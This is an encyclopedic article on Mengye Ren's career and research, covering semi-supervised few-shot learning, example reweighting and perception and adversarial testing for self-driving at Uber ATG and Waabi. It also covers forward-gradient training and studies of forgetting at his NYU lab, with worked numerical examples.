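# Mengye Ren: career and research from Toronto and Uber ATG to New York University

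## Doctoral research in Toronto: learning from few labels

Mengye Ren is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and computer vision. He teaches at New York University (NYU) as an assistant professor in both computer science and data science, and he runs the Agentic Learning AI Lab there. According to his NYU faculty biography, *Mengye Ren*, he aims to make machine learning "more natural and human-like", so that AI systems can keep learning and adapting in everyday environments.

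Ren did his PhD at the University of Toronto under Richard Zemel and Raquel Urtasun, and his thesis is dated 2021. According to the Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Mengye Ren*, he was also a senior research scientist from 2017 to 2021, working on self-driving vehicles at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) and at Waabi. He then became a visiting faculty researcher at Google Brain Toronto, where he worked with Geoffrey Hinton. By October 2022 he had joined NYU, the affiliation listed for him in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022).

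Ren's doctorate overlapped with his work at Uber ATG. The notice for an online talk in March 2021, NYU's *Steps towards making machine learning more natural* (2021), describes him as a PhD student and lists him at Uber ATG from 2017 to 2021. Ren dates the thesis to 2021 on his University of Toronto publication page, while the computer science bibliography dblp lists it under 2022. As a student he won two NVIDIA research pioneer awards and the Alexander Graham Bell Canada Graduate Fellowship, which a University of Maryland talk notice dates to 2018.

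Much of his research addresses the shortage of labelled data. An ordinary image classifier needs many labelled pictures, and its categories are fixed once training ends. In few-shot learning, a model learns to recognise a new category from a handful of labelled examples. A common approach is meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Continual learning deals with data that arrives in sequence and changes over time. Its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Self-supervised learning finds useful representations of data without human labels.

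His later papers on language models use a few more terms. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Safety fine-tuning uses examples of acceptable behaviour to make a model less harmful. A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends.

### The Toronto group

Zemel's paper list at the University of Toronto ranges from models of the visual cortex in the 1990s to fairness and few-shot learning. Urtasun was an associate professor at the university while also serving as chief scientist of Uber ATG and head of its Toronto office, according to NEXT Canada's *Raquel Urtasun*. That probably explains how a student of hers could hold a research job at Uber while finishing a doctorate. Renjie Liao also worked at Uber ATG during his PhD, which he finished in 2021 under the same two supervisors, and he visited Google Brain afterwards,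 according to the Vector Institute's *Renjie Liao*. Ren and Liao published together on normalisation, which rescales signals inside a neural network to steady its training.

Ren worked with Roger Grosse on how neural networks are trained. A 2017 paper of theirs describes a network that saves memory by recomputing its intermediate values instead of storing them. Ren also worked with Eleni Triantafillou on few-shot classification and with James Lucas on its theory, including lower bounds on the error of meta-learning methods.

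The earliest of the 43 publications listed in ML Anthology's *Ren, Mengye* is a NeurIPS 2015 paper, *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*. In it, Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) trained neural networks to answer simple questions about images without first detecting objects or dividing the image into regions. Their model did 1.8 times better than the only published results on an existing dataset. They also wrote an algorithm that turns image descriptions into questions with answers, and used it to build a dataset about ten times larger. The work already dealt with a shortage of labels, which it addressed by generating scarce question-answer pairs from plentiful image descriptions.

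### Prototypes and unlabelled images

Few-shot researchers at the time trained their models on many episodes. Each episode is a small classification problem with a few classes, a few labelled images of each, and further images of the same classes for the model to classify. A problem with five classes and one labelled image per class is called "five-way, one-shot". Researchers then tested the models on classes that did not appear in training.

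Prototypical Networks, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Zemel published in 2017, use a simple method to solve an episode. A neural network *h* turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training brings the embeddings of images from the same class close together. The prototype of a class is the mean of the embeddings of its labelled examples. A new image most probably belongs to the class with the nearest prototype.

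With one labelled picture per class, the prototype is simply that picture's embedding, however untypical the picture may be. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, therefore added a pool of unlabelled images to every episode and used them to correct the prototypes. The method first computes the ordinary prototype *p* of each class *c*. It then divides each unlabelled image *j* among the classes according to distance:

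$$w_{j,c} = \frac{\exp(-\|h(\tilde{x}_j) - p_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\|h(\tilde{x}_j) - p_{c'}\|^2)}$$

The shares *w* of one image add up to 1. Finally the method takes the mean again, counting each unlabelled image by its share. For *K* labelled examples of class *c*, the refined prototype is

$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} h(x_i) + \sum_j w_{j,c}\, h(\tilde{x}_j)}{K + \sum_j w_{j,c}}$$

Suppose that each embedding is a single number. Two images labelled goldfish lie at 0 and 1, so their prototype is 0.5. Two labelled shark lie at 2.5 and 3.5, so theirs is 3. An unlabelled image lies at 1.5. Its squared distances are 1 to the goldfish prototype and 2.25 to the shark prototype, which gives shares of about 0.78 and 0.22. The goldfish prototype moves to (0 + 1 + 0.78 × 1.5) / 2.78, or about 0.78, and the shark prototype to about 2.85. The border between the classes shifts from 1.75 to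 about 1.81, so a new image at 1.8 is now classified as a goldfish instead of a shark.

Soft shares let the network learn embeddings that suit the refinement, because they preserve the chain of derivatives that gradient descent needs and that a hard choice of one class would break. Rounds of refinement after the first did not improve the results.

The method runs into trouble when the pool contains images that belong to none of the classes, which Ren and his co-authors called distractors. They gave the example of someone who collects web pictures of unicycles and scooters and gets bicycles as well. Because each image's shares add up to 1, even an image far from every prototype counts in full. If a picture of a boat is added at 6 in the example above, nearly all of its share goes to the shark prototype, which moves from 2.85 to about 3.83, and a real shark at 2.2 is then classified as a goldfish.

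Ren and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one adds an extra cluster, centred at the origin, to capture the distractors. But distractors can come from many classes, so a single cluster fits them poorly. The second remedy masks each unlabelled image according to its distance from the prototype, relative to the average distance in the pool. A small neural network uses the spread of these distances to set a threshold and the steepness of the cutoff for each class. In the example, the boat lies at 1.6 times the average squared distance from the shark prototype, and the other unlabelled image at 0.4 times. With a threshold of 1 and a steep cutoff, the boat contributes almost nothing and the shark prototype returns to about 2.85.

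To test this the paper introduced a dataset, *tiered*ImageNet, with 779,165 images in 608 classes, all from the large ImageNet collection. The existing benchmark, *mini*ImageNet, had 100 classes, and its usual split put pipe organs in training and electric guitars in testing. A model could therefore profit from having seen similar things. *tiered*ImageNet groups its classes into 34 broad categories and keeps each category wholly on one side of the split, 20 for training, 6 for validation and 8 for testing. The experiments hid the labels of 90% of its images. Each episode had five classes to learn and, in the harder version, five distractor classes besides. Accuracy on *tiered*ImageNet, in per cent, came out as follows (guessing would give 20):

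| Method | One-shot | One-shot, distractors | Five-shot | Five-shot, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 46.5 | 46.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Refinement at test time only | 50.7 | 48.7 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| Refinement in training and testing | 51.5 | 49.9 | 70.3 | 68.3 |
| The same, with distractor cluster | 51.9 | 51.4 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| The same, with masking | 52.4 | 51.4 | 69.9 | 69.1 |

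Without distractors, 4.2 of the 5.9 points gained in the one-shot setting came from applying refinement at test time to a network that had never trained with it. With distractors, refinement at test time added only 2.2 points, and training with the refinement and the mask added another 2.7. The contrast was sharper on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. With distractors, plain refinement raised the baseline from 94.6% to just 95.0%, while masking reached 97.3%, almost as high as without distractors. On five-shot *mini*ImageNet with distractors, however, plain refinement did slightly better than masking, at 63.6% against 63.0%.

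Others soon improved on these figures. On one-shot *tiered*ImageNet with distractors, *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Learning with Prototypical Random Walks* (2019) reached 58.0%, though its five-shot result of 69.7% was barely higher than the 2018 one. *Task-Adaptive Clustering for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2020) also kept the distractors in the task, and reported that accuracy fell gradually as their number grew.

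### From episodes to an open world

Episodes are still artificial because the model is told how many classes there are, learns and is tested in separate phases, and discards what it has learned about those classes at the end. In 2019 Ren, Liao, Ethan Fetaya and Zemel made the task less artificial by testing a model on new classes together with a base set that it already knew. Ren called his thesis *Open-world machine learning with limited labeled data*. In an open world, unfamiliar classes can appear at any time, and a system has to recognize that they are unfamiliar. The distractors in the 2018 work were an early case, but the model only had to keep them from interfering and never had to learn them.

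*Wandering Within a World* (Ren, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2020), an ICLR 2021 paper, presents the fullest version of the problem from these years. It starts from the way people learn names. We meet people one at a time, in places we return to, and sometimes nobody tells us the name. The model in the paper sees a stream of images and, at each step, must name the object or answer "new". It then learns from the image and its label, though in one version of the task the label is often missing. The stream also moves between environments, such as rooms, and comes back to earlier ones. The model is never told which environment it is in, but guessing can help it because certain objects belong to certain places.

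The team built RoamingRooms, the most realistic of three datasets, by sending a simulated agent on random walks through 90 scanned indoor spaces. Each frame from the agent's camera had one object highlighted, and the dataset included more than 7,000 distinct objects. In 30% of cases, the next frame showed the same object. The other two datasets consisted of similar streams of Omniglot characters and ImageNet pictures.

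The model, contextual prototypical memory, applies the prototypes from the 2018 work to the stream. In its basic form, it keeps a running mean for each class. When a new example with embedding *h* arrives, a prototype *p* based on *c* examples becomes (*cp* + *h*) / (*c* + 1). If an image is too far from every prototype, the model classifies it as "new". A recurrent neural network maintains a summary of recent images, adds it to each embedding, and adjusts the threshold for "new" at each step. When an image has no label, the model uses its own prediction to update the prototypes. It uses a separate threshold for these updates because a wrong update damages a prototype for the rest of the stream.

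Ren and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which here measures how well a model both tells known objects from new ones and names the known ones. With all labels given, their model reached 94.2 on the character stream, against 90.5 for the same kind of memory without the recurrent network. On the ImageNet stream it reached 34.4, against 26.8 for the best competitor. The lead was smallest on RoamingRooms, the setting closest to the one that motivated the work, where their model scored 89.1 and a competitor that adjusts its weights by gradient descent after each labelled image scored 88.0. A control experiment supports the explanation that their model benefits from context. When the team shuffled the character stream, their model lost part of its advantage, while the memory without a recurrent network had never gained anything from the order.

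The team also measured forgetting. On the character stream, for classes whose label the model had seen once, accuracy was 96.1% one or two steps later and 84.6% after 51 to 100 steps. Without the recurrent network, the figures were 88.8% and 81.1%, so context helped most with the recent past. With three labels per class and many images unlabelled, the model without the recurrent network did better over the longest interval, at 96.8% compared with 92.9%. A similar reversal appeared on the ImageNet stream, and the team suspected that fluctuations in the recurrent network disturb the prototypes over time. The streams were only 100 or 150 images long, and the memory started empty each time. The design mostly avoided the question of how a network retains what it has learned over much longer stretches, when training changes its own weights.

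## Self-driving research at Uber ATG and Waabi

Ren worked on self-driving vehicles for Uber while writing his few-shot papers at the university. On 8 May 2017, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, announced in *Transforming transportation in Toronto* (2017) that Urtasun would lead a new Uber ATG branch in Toronto, the unit's first outside the United States. *Uber setting up artificial intelligence lab in Toronto* (2017) reported that she would bring eight students with her and keep one day a week for the university.

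The lab developed the software that a car uses to recognise its surroundings and decide how to move. Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, told Sorensen (2018) that Urtasun's team was building the AI software used in Uber's self-driving cars. By January 2019 the Toronto office had 50 to 60 employees.

Ren's University of Toronto publication page lists 23 papers with Urtasun between 2017 and 2021, including workshop papers and preprints. Wenyuan Zeng, Bin Yang and Yuwen Xiong each co-authored five of them. Some of the papers apply themes from his thesis to driving. A 2019 paper deals with unknown kinds of objects on the road, and a 2021 paper deals with choosing which parts of a scene are worth labelling.

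### Learning which examples to trust

Driving datasets contain many ordinary cars but few ambulances or stray animals, and the people who label them make mistakes. A common remedy is to weight training examples by the network's loss, which measures its error on each one. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the usual weighting rules contradict each other. The rule for wrong labels favours examples with a small loss, because their labels are more likely to be right, while the rule for imbalance favours examples with a large loss, because they more often belong to the rare class. Neither rule works when a dataset has both faults, so the researchers used a small, balanced set of correctly labelled examples to decide which of the others help.

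At every training step, the algorithm draws *n* examples from the noisy data and *m* from the clean set. Let θ be the network's parameters, *f<sub>i</sub>* the loss on noisy example *i*, and *f<sub>j</sub><sup>v</sup>* the loss on clean example *j*. The algorithm first sets up a trial gradient step of size α, in which each noisy example has its own weight ε:

$$\hat{\theta}(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

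All these weights start at zero. The algorithm then works out how the average clean loss would change if each weight rose slightly:

$$u_i = -\eta \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j^{v}\big(\hat{\theta}(\epsilon)\big)\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

A positive *u* means that learning from the example would lower the clean loss. The factor η is another step size, which cancels in the last stage, where the algorithm clips negative values to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1:

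$$w_i = \frac{\max(u_i, 0)}{\sum_k \max(u_k, 0)}$$

If no example in the batch helps, every weight is zero. The actual update then starts from the original θ and uses these weights.

By the chain rule, *u* is proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the average clean gradient. Suppose a network has two parameters and the average clean gradient is (2, 1). Three noisy examples have the gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 1), and the third is a bicycle that someone labelled as a car. The dot products are 3, 1 and −3. Clipping the negative value to 0 and normalising gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The weighted gradient is (1, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the clean loss by about 2.5α. With equal weights, the gradient would be (0, 0.33) and the loss would fall by only about 0.33α, because the mislabelled example would cancel most of what the other two contribute.

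The extra calculations roughly triple the training time but add no settings to tune. The paper proves that the loss on the clean set never rises from one step to the next if the losses are smooth, the gradients are bounded, the learning rate is small enough, and each step uses the whole clean set.

Although driving supplied part of the motivation, the experiments used small standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The team corrupted 40% of the labels in two ways. In the first, a wrong label could be any other class, and the method had 1,000 clean images. In the second, every wrong label was the same "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook objects, and the method had ten clean images per class. The two settings used different networks. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

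| Method | CIFAR-10, any class | CIFAR-100, any class | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on clean images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights, no clean images | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

When the errors were spread over all classes, the random weights in the third row came surprisingly close to the learned ones on CIFAR-10, within a point, without any clean data. Ren and colleagues suspected that random weighting acts as a strong regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Most of the gain in that column therefore has little to do with identifying bad labels. The background errors are a better test, since random weights did much worse there. But stopping ordinary training early and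 then fine-tuning on the clean images still reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, just 1.5 points behind the learned weights. On CIFAR-100, the learned weights led the best competitor by about 3.5 points.

The clean set could be very small. On CIFAR-10 with background errors, cutting it to 15 images lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 didn't improve accuracy further. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean images to reach similar accuracy.

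To test the method on class imbalance, the team trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines, using 5,000 images that were mostly nines. Ten of these images, split evenly between the two digits, served as the clean set. With 200 nines for each four, or about 25 fours in total, the method's error rate rose by only around two percentage points. The usual remedies, such as showing the rare class more often, did far worse.

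### Faster perception and cautious planning

A self-driving car also has to interpret its surroundings quickly. Its main sensor in these papers is LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. An ordinary convolutional network uses as much computation on the buildings beside a road as on the road. *SBNet* (Ren, Pokrovsky and colleagues, 2018) divides the scene, viewed from above, into overlapping blocks and runs the network only on the relevant ones. It collects these blocks, processes them together and puts the results back in place.

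Using a stored map of roads and pavements, the detector skipped 70% of the scene and ran 1.78 times as fast. When a small network predicted the relevant areas instead, it skipped 86% and ran 2.66 times as fast, cutting the time per scene from 88 to 33 milliseconds. Average precision hardly changed, going from 75.7 to 76.0 with the map and from 73.3 to 73.0 with predicted areas. But the team counted only vehicles on the road, so these scores don't measure whether the detector would miss something approaching from off the road.

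A self-driving car must detect the objects around it, predict where they will go and plan its own path. Detectors usually draw a box around each object and discard those that fall below a confidence threshold, so the planner receives no information about a pedestrian whom the detector only half recognised. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) replaced the boxes with maps that a person can inspect. Their system, P3, divides the ground into squares 40 centimetres wide. For each square, at half-second intervals up to five seconds ahead, it estimates the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be there, including ones hidden from view. It then compares many possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. Paths are penalised for crossing squares that are likely to be occupied and for driving fast close to them. The penalties differ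 by type of object, so the car can pass closer to a parked vehicle than to an oncoming one.

The team trained the whole system together on recordings of human driving. In tests on recorded scenes, its planned path led to a collision within five seconds in 1.78% of cases, compared with 2.94% for an earlier planner that Ren had helped design. In these open-loop tests, the system planned once and followed that plan for the full five seconds. The team also ran a closed-loop simulation in which the system replanned every tenth of a second. In 80 difficult scenes, vehicles emerged from hidden positions and did not give way. P3 collided in 9.8% of the runs, compared with 18.5% for a version that predicted individual trajectories instead of occupied squares. P3 also drove a little more slowly than that version.

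### Searching for failures

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) introduced an automated search for difficult test scenes that tests the whole self-driving system, from sensor data to planned path. Engineers usually write such scenes by hand, which is slow and likely to miss failures that nobody anticipated. Most earlier automated searches gave the planner the exact positions of all other vehicles, so they could not expose perception errors.

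AdvSim begins with a recorded scene and picks a vehicle near the self-driving car. It changes that vehicle's starting state, acceleration and steering within set limits, and a simple physical model turns the changes into a trajectory. The vehicle must not hit other road users or cross the path that the human driver took in the recording, so at least one safe path remains. AdvSim then edits the LiDAR data to match by removing the vehicle's points, filling in the background, inserting the vehicle at its new position and deleting any points it now hides.

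The driving system receives one second of this data and plans the next five seconds. AdvSim scores the plan by how far it departs from the human's path and how badly it collides, and uses the score to choose the next change. AdvSim needs no access to the system's inner workings. The best search method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model of earlier results to decide what to try next. Against P3, it produced collisions in 28.5% of scenes after 75 attempts per scene, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% after 1,600.

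The team tested four driving systems on 409 scenes from North American cities, having selected the six seconds of each recording with the greatest risk of collision. The figures below give the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within five seconds:

| Driving system | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation of human driving | 20.4 | 25.2 |
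| Neural Motion Planner | 14.5 | 42.2 |
| Earlier planner co-designed by Ren | 12.1 | 31.6 |
| P3 | 8.5 | 32.0 |

The average rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, about 2.4 times the original. The paper describes this as an increase of over 200%, which its figures do not support. Perception also worsened, with the Neural Motion Planner's detection score falling from 81.7 to 72.7. This supports the case for testing the whole system, though some of the drop may come from imperfections in the simulated LiDAR points.

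Many failures were specific to one system. In scenes that AdvSim had found by attacking the Neural Motion Planner, that system collided 42.2% of the time, but P3 collided only 14.0% of the time. A fixed collection of hard scenes would therefore be a weak test of a new system, so engineers would need to run the search again.

Wang and colleagues also used the altered scenes as training data. The human's original path remained safe in these scenes, so it could still serve as the correct answer. Retraining reduced P3's collision rate from 32.0% to 17.7% on altered scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% on the original scenes. Training on difficult real scenes alone provided most of this benefit, reducing the two rates to 21.1% and 7.0%.

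Three papers, all with James Tu as first author, studied attacks on perception systems. They showed that an object of a carefully chosen shape on a vehicle's roof can hide the vehicle from LiDAR detectors, that adding a camera does not remove this weakness, and that false messages can mislead cars that share perception data. Training on such attacks made the systems more resistant.

These numbers are collision rates in test scenes, not accident rates on the road. P3 collided in 1.78% of the scenes in its own paper and in 8.5% of AdvSim's unaltered scenes, probably in large part because the AdvSim team had picked risky moments. Estimating safety on the road would also require knowing how often each situation occurs, but AdvSim searches for the worst case regardless of its likelihood. Its simulated traffic follows fixed paths, while real drivers brake and swerve in response to one another.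 A real car also keeps replanning, so it may avoid a collision that an open-loop test would count. The search changes only how vehicles move, so it doesn't test heavy rain or faulty sensors.

### From Uber ATG to Waabi

On 7 December 2020 the self-driving company Aurora (2020) announced that it was acquiring ATG and that Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora. Uber received a 26% stake, according to Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020). The deal left out the Toronto lab. An Aurora spokesperson told BetaKit that the company preferred to combine research with engineering instead of keeping a separate research team (*Toronto R&D team won't join Aurora in Uber ATG acquisition*). The Toronto employees had 60 days to apply for other jobs at Uber.

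Urtasun launched Waabi on 8 June 2021 with US$83.5 million and a team of about 40 (Balakrishnan, 2021, *AI superstar Raquel Urtasun launches autonomous-vehicle startup with US$83.5M round*). The investors included Uber, Aurora and Geoffrey Hinton. Waabi chose long-haul trucking because motorways are more predictable than city streets. Urtasun said Waabi's technology could train and test a driving system with far less driving on real roads, an aim similar to AdvSim's. Ren followed her to the company but left in 2021.

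Waabi has since moved to expand from trucks into robotaxis. In January 2026 it raised $750 million, and Uber committed up to $250 million more, tied to milestones in a plan for at least 25,000 robotaxis (Axios, *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis*, 2026). At that time the Volvo trucks running its software in Texas still carried safety drivers. Urtasun told Fortune (2026) that Waabi would not go fully driverless until the Volvo truck platform was validated. In September its chief operating officer, Lior Ron, expected deployment across the southern United States by the following year, once Volvo had finished validation (Nichols, *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, 2026). By early December, Waabi's trucks were delivering cement for data centres in Texas (Nichols, *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data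 centres in Texas*, 2026).

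## Google Brain and the NYU lab: people and research themes

After Waabi, Ren took the visiting post at Google Brain Toronto, where he and Hinton looked for a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. In backpropagation, a network processes an input layer by layer and measures the error of its output. A backward pass carries the error back through the same connections to work out how each weight should change. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper that made the method widely known. But Ren and colleagues noted that brains do not form matching backward connections. The backward pass also limits how far engineers can split a network across processors working in parallel.

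### Training without backpropagation

One alternative, called forward gradient, picks a random direction *v* in which to change the weights and calculates, during the forward pass, how steeply the loss rises in that direction. The estimated gradient is this slope multiplied by *v*. Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (2, 1) and each entry of *v* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The direction (1, 1) has slope 3 and gives the estimate (3, 3), while (1, −1) has slope 1 and gives (1, −1). The two opposite directions give the same two estimates. The estimates average to the true gradient, (2, 1), but each one is well off. The noise grows with the number of weights, and deep networks have millions of them.

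Ren and his co-authors reduced the noise in two ways. First, they perturbed the activities of the network's units instead of the weights. For the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, the estimate becomes

$$g(w_{ij}) = x_i \Big(\sum_{k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\, u_k\Big)\, u_j$$

Here *L* is the loss, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input from unit *i*, *z<sub>k</sub>* is the activity of unit *k* before its nonlinear function, and *u* is the random perturbation. The forward pass computes the whole sum as one number, so no backward pass is needed. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but only 512 activities to perturb. The team proved that perturbing activities instead of weights divides the variance by roughly the number of inputs.

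The noise still grows with the width of a layer, so the team's second step was to give small parts of the network their own losses. They divided the network by blocks of layers, patches of the image and groups of features. One of the larger networks had about a quarter of a million losses. A single patch rarely shows enough of an object to classify it, so each loss uses features from the whole image but trains only its own part of the network.

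The table gives test error in per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Feedback alignment is an older alternative that sends errors back through random connections.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.4 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Local losses with exact gradients | 2.8 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Local losses with perturbed activities | 2.6 | 30.7 | 58.4 |
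| Perturbed activities alone | 3.8 | 59.7 | 98.8 |
| Best variant of feedback alignment | 2.5 | 38.8 | 85.5 |

On ImageNet, the new method made far fewer errors than feedback alignment but remained about 22 points behind backpropagation. Using local losses accounts for nearly 18 of those points, even with exact gradients, and estimating the gradients randomly adds only four. The team had therefore largely dealt with the noise, but local losses meant that the layers no longer learned to work together. The good CIFAR-10 result should be read with some caution, because backpropagation itself misclassified a third of the images in this set-up, while ordinary convolutional networks get well under a tenth wrong. The last layer also still used backpropagation.

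*Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) tried replacing the random directions to test with gradients from local losses. Ren returned to the subject with Frank Wu in an ICLR 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The paper presents action-conditioned root mean squared Q-functions (ARQ), which the Agentic Learning AI Lab describes as a way to estimate the value of actions without backpropagation. ARQ relies on a "goodness function", a score that each layer computes from its own activity.

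### The NYU lab

Ren was at NYU by late 2022, the year his lab began. He names three current research topics: visual representation learning and planning "in the wild"; adaptive agents and foundation models (large general-purpose models); and few-shot concept learning, reasoning and abstraction. He has taught graduate machine learning since spring 2023, and he taught graduate deep learning in 2024. In 2025 he started a course on embodied learning and vision, which covers agents that learn from their own point of view.

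The lab overlaps with CILVR, NYU's research group for computational intelligence, learning, vision and robotics. Ren and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, jointly advise the PhD student Ying Wang there, according to the Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Ying Wang*. Ren alone advises Ryan Teehan, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *PhD Students*. Teehan co-wrote Daily Oracle, a news-forecasting benchmark. He and Jack Lu led a study of how language models check answers. Lu also led work on image generation and on adapting language models from a few examples. Yanlai Yang, Chris Hoang and Alex Wang led papers on forgetting and on learning from video.

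LeCun has worked with the lab on video and planning. Brenden Lake worked with Ren on two projects related to human learning. One trained models on video from a child's perspective, and the other gave language models a way to learn new concepts. Michael Mozer, of Google DeepMind and the University of Colorado, co-wrote the lab's main study of forgetting. Zemel, by then at Columbia University, kept working with Ren on continual learning, and Andrew Gordon Wilson worked with Ren and Ying Wang on using language models to cluster data.

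### Recovery before the repeat

Ren's Toronto work on image streams had mostly avoided forgetting in a network's own weights. *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) examined how training language models on data in a fixed, repeating order affects such forgetting. Developers usually shuffle training data, but people often encounter the same things in the same order, as in a morning routine.

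They fine-tuned Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on news articles. In the main experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters took ten training steps on the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article before moving to the next. It went through the same 100 articles in the same order five times, and its input never contained more than one article at once. The team measured the model's loss on these same articles to test what it had retained.

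In the first round, the model forgot article 1 as expected, with its loss on that article rising as it trained on the others. In the second round, the loss rose until about article 60 and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to article 1, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that round. Yang and colleagues called this anticipatory recovery. It also appeared for the other articles, but not when the team shuffled the order every round.

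They measured the effect with a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{after}}}$$

The three losses, each averaged over all articles, are the highest value between two visits, the value just before the second visit, and the value just after the first. If the loss is 1 after training on an article, rises to 3, and then falls to 1.8 before the article returns, the score is (3 − 1.8) / (3 − 1), or 0.6.

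Larger models recovered more, and the score rose sharply between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Pre-training strengthened the effect but was not essential, since models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters also recovered when trained from random weights. In versions of the larger model with different depths and widths, noticeable recovery required at least eight layers and a width of at least 512.

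A fixed order also improved performance on whatever came next. In a separate experiment with 100 longer extracts, the team recorded the loss on each article just before the model trained on it, leaving out the first round:

| Parameters | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

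The fixed order lowered the loss by 19% to 32%. The biggest reduction came at 1 billion parameters, so the reduction, unlike the recovery score, did not grow steadily with model size.

The evidence suggests that neighbouring articles in the sequence come to have similar representations. This is a simpler explanation than the one implied by the word "anticipatory", that the model learns which article comes next. Learning the order would not explain why training on an article reduced the loss on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after it.

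Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model. Each article is a fixed list of numbers *x<sub>i</sub>*. A slowly changing matrix *P* turns it into a representation *Px<sub>i</sub>*, while a fast vector *w* adapts to the current article. In the simplest version, the loss is half the squared distance between *Px<sub>i</sub>* and *w*. On each article, *P* takes a small step that brings *Px<sub>i</sub>* closer to *w*, and *w* then jumps to *Px<sub>i</sub>*. Because *w* still equals the previous article's representation when *P* changes, each step pulls the representations of consecutive articles together. After the last article, training returns to the first, and the representations gradually form a ring. As training moves round the ring, *w* approaches the next article's representation, and the loss on that article falls before training reaches it.

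The real networks showed a similar pattern. The last-layer weights of the 1-billion-parameter model, reduced to their three main directions of variation, traced a narrowing helix with one turn per round. Just before an article came up again, the weights moved closer to where they had been when it last appeared.

The toy model doesn't explain why recovery is stronger in language models than in the image classifiers the team also tested. Recovery in the toy model keeps growing over many rounds, while in language models it peaks after two or three. Exact repetition is also rare in everyday settings. Recovery was weaker but still occurred when the team hid up to 30% of the tokens or shifted the extract by up to 128 tokens, though it still depended on a regular order.

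### When replay makes forgetting worse

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. It often works, but Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, including Ren and Zemel, proved in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (2025) that it can also make forgetting worse, even when the data contain no errors and a single model could solve every task.

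Their proofs concern linear regression, in which a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each task has too few examples to determine all the weights, and training makes the smallest change to them that fits the current task. In a small example of how replay can backfire, a model has three weights, all zero, and perfectly fits two old examples, *a* = (1, 0, 0) and *b* = (1, 1, 1), both with the target 0. A new task then adds *c* = (0, 0, 1) with the target 1.

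Without replay, the weights become (0, 0, 1). The prediction for *a* is still right, but the prediction for *b* is now 1, a squared error of 1. If the model replays *b* while learning *c*, the weights become (−0.5, −0.5, 1), which fit *b* but give −0.5 for *a*, a squared error of 0.25. Suppose there were 100 earlier tasks, all containing *a* and only one containing *b*. The average error per earlier task is then 0.01 without replay and 0.25 with it. Yet the tasks do not conflict, because the weights (0, −1, 1) fit all three examples.

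The worst-case theorem generalises this exchange of errors. For any number of tasks *T*, there is a sequence in which forgetting without replay shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, while replaying one badly chosen example keeps it above a fixed level. The team also proved that, for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, even when the number of replayed examples is proportional to the number of weights.

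The proofs also show that replay can't increase forgetting in this setting if the model would have forgotten nothing without it. With two tasks, replay doesn't increase forgetting on average over random true solutions if the directions that the tasks leave undetermined are at least 45 degrees apart.

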